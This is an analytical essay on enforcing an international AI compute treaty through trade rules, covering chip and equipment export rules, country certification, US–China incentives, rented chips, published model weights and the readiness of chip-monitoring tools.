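| Sale or transfer | To a member | To a non-member |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumed approved | Presumed denied |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Needs the consent of every Executive Council member | Presumed denied |
| Other advanced chips and equipment for making them | Unrestricted | Needs authorisation |

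The Executive Council would start with two members, the United States and China. The treaty's technical body would track each AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and members would have to give the body 14 days' notice before moving chips. A factory whose output the body couldn't track would have to stop making AI chips. Sales to non-members would face a presumption of denial, which is slightly weaker than a ban because the body could still approve a sale.

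Equipment gets stricter treatment than chips because it can keep producing them for years. Suppose one country imports 10,000 chips and another imports the equipment to make 10,000 chips a year, and that each chip works for five years. If both leave the treaty five years later and can't buy anything more, the first will have no working chips, while the second will have 50,000 and can keep replacing them. Scher and colleagues worry in particular about a country that joins, builds up a chip industry and then withdraws, so the Council would have to consider that risk before approving a sale.

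The consent rule applies even to transfers within a member country. China could therefore stop ASML from equipping a factory in Arizona, and the United States could stop it from equipping one in Shanghai. The rule treats both countries equally, but two rivals could easily block each other's replacement machines as well as additional ones, which would gradually reduce the world's chip capacity.

Taiwan is a harder problem, because China claims it and would be unlikely to accept it as a member. If the technical body treated Taiwan as a non-member, it would presumably refuse to let ASML sell machines to the company that makes most of the world's AI chips. The whole trade system would therefore depend on a side arrangement with Taiwan. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan declare itself bound by the agreement and accept inspections, as it already does for nuclear material even though it doesn't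 belong to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposed a broader penalty. An international organisation would certify countries rather than companies, after checking that each government properly oversees its AI developers. Members would ban imports from uncertified countries if the goods contain AI or were made using it. They could also refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. The proposal was partly modelled on the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits how governments oversee airline safety.

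This plan would put pressure even on a country that makes its own chips. That country's government could ignore a ban on chip imports but still care a great deal about selling cars and phones abroad. Certification would also cost little for a country with no large AI developers to oversee.

But the import ban would be very difficult to apply. Engineers now use AI to design all kinds of products and write their software, and a customs officer can't tell from a finished phone whether they did. The parties to the Montreal Protocol gave up a similar plan for circuit boards cleaned with CFCs. Banning all goods that might involve AI would come close to a general embargo, which few members would want to impose on a large trading partner. A narrower ban on AI services and on products that run an AI model, such as self-driving cars, would be more practical.

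Trager was more cautious a year later in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024), which describes nationally enforced standards as promising for governing how people use AI, but less workable when countries compete by lowering them. The 2023 proposal also covered only civilian AI, so a country's armed forces could train any model without the country losing its certificate.

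### If the United States and China both join

In the model based on Barrett's work, a country joins if losing its trade with members would cost more than complying. Complying costs 4 in the model, and losing all supply of the restricted goods costs 10. For AI chips, the loss depends on how much of its supply the country could not replace.

If the United States, China and the main supplier countries are all members, a country without a chip industry might lose 95 per cent of its supply by staying out, which would cost it 9.5. Complying would probably cost it less than 4, because most countries have no company that trains models above the limit. For a country whose companies only use AI, the cost might be 1. The threat of losing supply is therefore stronger than Kigali's ban on HFC trade, since HFC limits require even the smallest member to change its refrigerants.

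Trade restrictions would also be easier to start for AI chips than for HFCs. A country that joins an HFC agreement early and stops trading with non-members may lose its own suppliers, whereas the first members of an AI agreement would lose only customers if they are the countries that supply the chips. Nvidia would still object, but a country considering membership could be sure of being able to buy chips from other members.

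### If one of them stays out

The threat of losing foreign chips is much weaker against China. Nvidia had 34 per cent of the Chinese market, and according to Li, all foreign companies together had less than half. If losing all its chips would harm China by 10, and every chip counts equally, losing foreign supply would harm it by between 3.4 and 5. Complying could easily harm it by 8, because its developers would have to stop training their best models.

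| Country outside | Share of supply lost | Cost of staying out | Cost of complying | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small country, both powers inside | 95% | 9.5 | 1 | Joins |
| China, everyone else inside | 34–50% | 3.4–5 | 8 | Stays out |

The costs are illustrative, and counting chips understates China's loss because Nvidia's chips are more powerful. But American controls already stop Nvidia from selling its best chips to China, so a treaty ban would cut off only the chips those controls still allow.

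If China stayed outside the agreement, the United States could still put pressure on smaller countries for a few years. Huawei's total output is about 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and Chinese companies are still buying Nvidia chips, so China has little computing power to spare for export. That pressure will weaken as Chinese production grows.

Limiting a country to a small share of the world's chips also does not guarantee safety. If all of Huawei's chips from 2026 were as fast as its best one, they would equal 750,000 H100s. Running at half speed, 1 per cent of them could finish a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft, in about three days. If a single training run can cause a catastrophe, as Scher and colleagues believe, a trade ban that leaves a country with 4 per cent of the world's computing power is not enough to prevent one.

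If the United States stayed out instead, the member governments of Taiwan and the Netherlands could cripple the American chip industry by refusing to supply it, though it is very hard to imagine either doing so. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips. But Taiwan relies on American military support, and American export rules also reach many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

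Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They do see a strong precedent for non-proliferation, in which countries that have a technology keep it from others. Trade rules probably can't make the United States or China want an agreement, but they could help the two countries enforce one they both wanted.

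### Rented chips

Scher and colleagues' draft would stop a non-member from buying chips, but the non-member could still use the internet to rent chips located in a member country. The Kigali Amendment has a similar gap, because a non-party can still buy an air conditioner filled with HFC.

The gap is less harmful for AI in one respect, because a rented chip stays in a data centre where inspectors can enforce the training limit, while the gas in an exported air conditioner leaves the members' control. A non-member could rent chips to run existing models but not to train a banned one.

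Renting does more harm to the incentive to join. Suppose owning chips is worth 10 to a country, and renting them provides 80 per cent of that benefit. The country then loses only 2 by staying out, instead of 10, so it will stay out if it would lose 4 by complying. Scher and colleagues note that members could also ban outsiders from renting chips or from using AI models over the internet. Members could announce the ban several years before it takes effect, as the parties did with HFCs, so that hospitals and companies in countries that are slow to join don't lose access overnight.

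The United States has begun to restrict rented computing through its export controls. Since 19 November 2026, a company has needed a licence to ship advanced chips to any foreign data centre that it knows will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, or about 758 H100-equivalents. Data centres that are linked to work as one are counted together. Those already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

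A limit of 758 H100-equivalents would be far too loose for Scher and colleagues' treaty. Chips with that much computing power, running at half speed, could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month. Because the rule controls shipments of chips, it also works poorly for chips that never leave the United States. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write in *No Red Flags* that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

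### Downloadable models

Model weights are even harder to control than rented chips. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can refuse foreign customers, but once it publishes them, anyone can copy them. Like an air conditioner filled with HFCs, published weights carry something that the exporting country has restricted. For example, a country can download DeepSeek-R1 and get the result of a training run four times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft without importing any chips.

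How much published models matter depends on the type of limit. If no member may train a model above 10²⁴ FLOP, members will have no new models above that level to publish. Outsiders could use older models, but would need many chips to improve them much. Under national quotas, one member could use its whole quota to train a very powerful model and then publish it for everyone. A quota system would therefore need a rule about which models developers may release.

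If China stayed out of the agreement, no rule among members would stop it from publishing its models. Members would instead have to police downloads by their own citizens, which would be intrusive and probably futile, since a model file fits on an ordinary hard drive.

In the same November rule, BIS removed the category for AI model weights that it had created in January 2025. The United States thus tightened its rules on the chips that Chinese companies can rent while dropping a control on the models made with such chips.

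### What monitoring can do so far

Rules on chip sales have to work after the sale too, because a buyer can resell a chip or use it for something else. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. If an H100 and its share of the data centre's equipment use about 1.4 kilowatts, that would be roughly a million H100s, with more computing power than all the chips Huawei will make in 2026.

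Part of their evidence is a mismatch in trade records like the one between HFC exporters and importers. China records imports of Taiwanese servers worth 75 times as much as Taiwan reports sending. Much of the gap has an innocent explanation, since China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it went first. The figures also include ordinary servers. But servers that reached China through Indonesia and Malaysia had an average price of $350,000 to $450,000, which is hard to explain unless many contained AI chips. Nanos and colleagues put the value at $11 billion or more in 2026. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells data on the chip trade, so the estimate deserves some caution.

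*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* assesses 20 technical tools for monitoring chips and enforcing limits on their use. The simplest are ready, while several that a treaty would need most are not:

| Tool | Readiness in April 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' usage and billing records | Usable now | Don't cover privately owned data centres |
| Electricity monitoring | Usable now for finding large sites | Can't distinguish AI training from, say, climate simulation |
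| Software that recognises AI training | Usable now with cooperative operators | Not properly tested on operators who try to hide it |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | Companies don't share what they know about customers |
| Meters built into chips | Needs research | No working prototype |

In tests, the recognition software identified training correctly 95 per cent of the time, but the operators were not trying to hide it. H100s already contain counters that record how many operations they perform, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and the paper considers them the weakest option against a determined opponent. A meter that shows when somebody has tampered with it, like the seals that nuclear inspectors use, is a more realistic aim than one that nobody can break.

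Chip companies might need 18 months to four years to develop secure meters, and it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. If work started at the beginning of 2027, the meters would come into wide use sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then China may have its own advanced lithography machines, which would leave the governments that now control the supply of chips with less power to insist on meters. The paper warns that the chance to require meters is shrinking about as quickly as the meters are likely to become available.

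A treaty signed before then would have to rely mostly on people. Scher and colleagues would station inspectors in data centres and have operators switch off any chips whose use couldn't be verified. Slow cables between chips could also hinder training, which needs far more communication between chips than running a finished model does. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful about how fast secure hardware could spread. They think technicians could add security features to existing chips within one or two years of the features being developed, provided that officials already knew where the chips were.

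### Export controls and rivalry

Chips can be a reward for joining only if countries believe they will get them. The United States already withholds chips from China for a different reason. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the November rule's stated purpose is to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips. BIS (2026) also mentioned promoting American technology around the world when it announced the rule. Neither aim involves limiting American developers.

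BIS released the rule the same week President Trump was due to visit China, which can't have helped, and American officials were preparing for a Chinese response, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the United States will use any trade rule to stay ahead, and that it could withdraw a promise of chips the next time its policy changes.

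China has also had time to reduce its need for the reward, and each year of controls gives Chinese companies another reason to build their own supply. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says the company had about 95 per cent of the Chinese market before the controls. *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that by the time Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, one of its more advanced chips, the Chinese government had begun encouraging companies to buy domestic chips.

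But access to American chips is still a valuable reward. Chinese companies bought 678,000 Nvidia chips in six months, and people would not smuggle billions of dollars' worth of servers if Huawei's were just as good. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues for keeping the controls because they work, and projects that the best American chips will be seventeen times as powerful as Huawei's by 2027. If that's true, the controls have given the United States something substantial to offer. A training limit would make that access somewhat less valuable, since members could use extra chips only to run models or do small training runs.

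The objection is therefore stronger on whether China would trust the offer than on whether China would value it. Under Kigali, even a non-party can keep trading if it meets the limits, whereas the American controls depend on where a company has its headquarters, so accepting a limit on AI would not exempt a Chinese company from them. To make the offer believable, the United States would have to promise in the treaty to lift its chip controls on a fixed date once inspectors had confirmed China's compliance.

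Scher and colleagues' draft presumes approval for chip sales between members, but each member of the Executive Council can veto the technical body's decisions. The United States could apparently use that veto to block a sale to China even if China had followed every rule. A stronger draft would remove the veto over chip sales to members in good standing and keep it for sales of chipmaking equipment, because the effects of a mistaken sale would last much longer.
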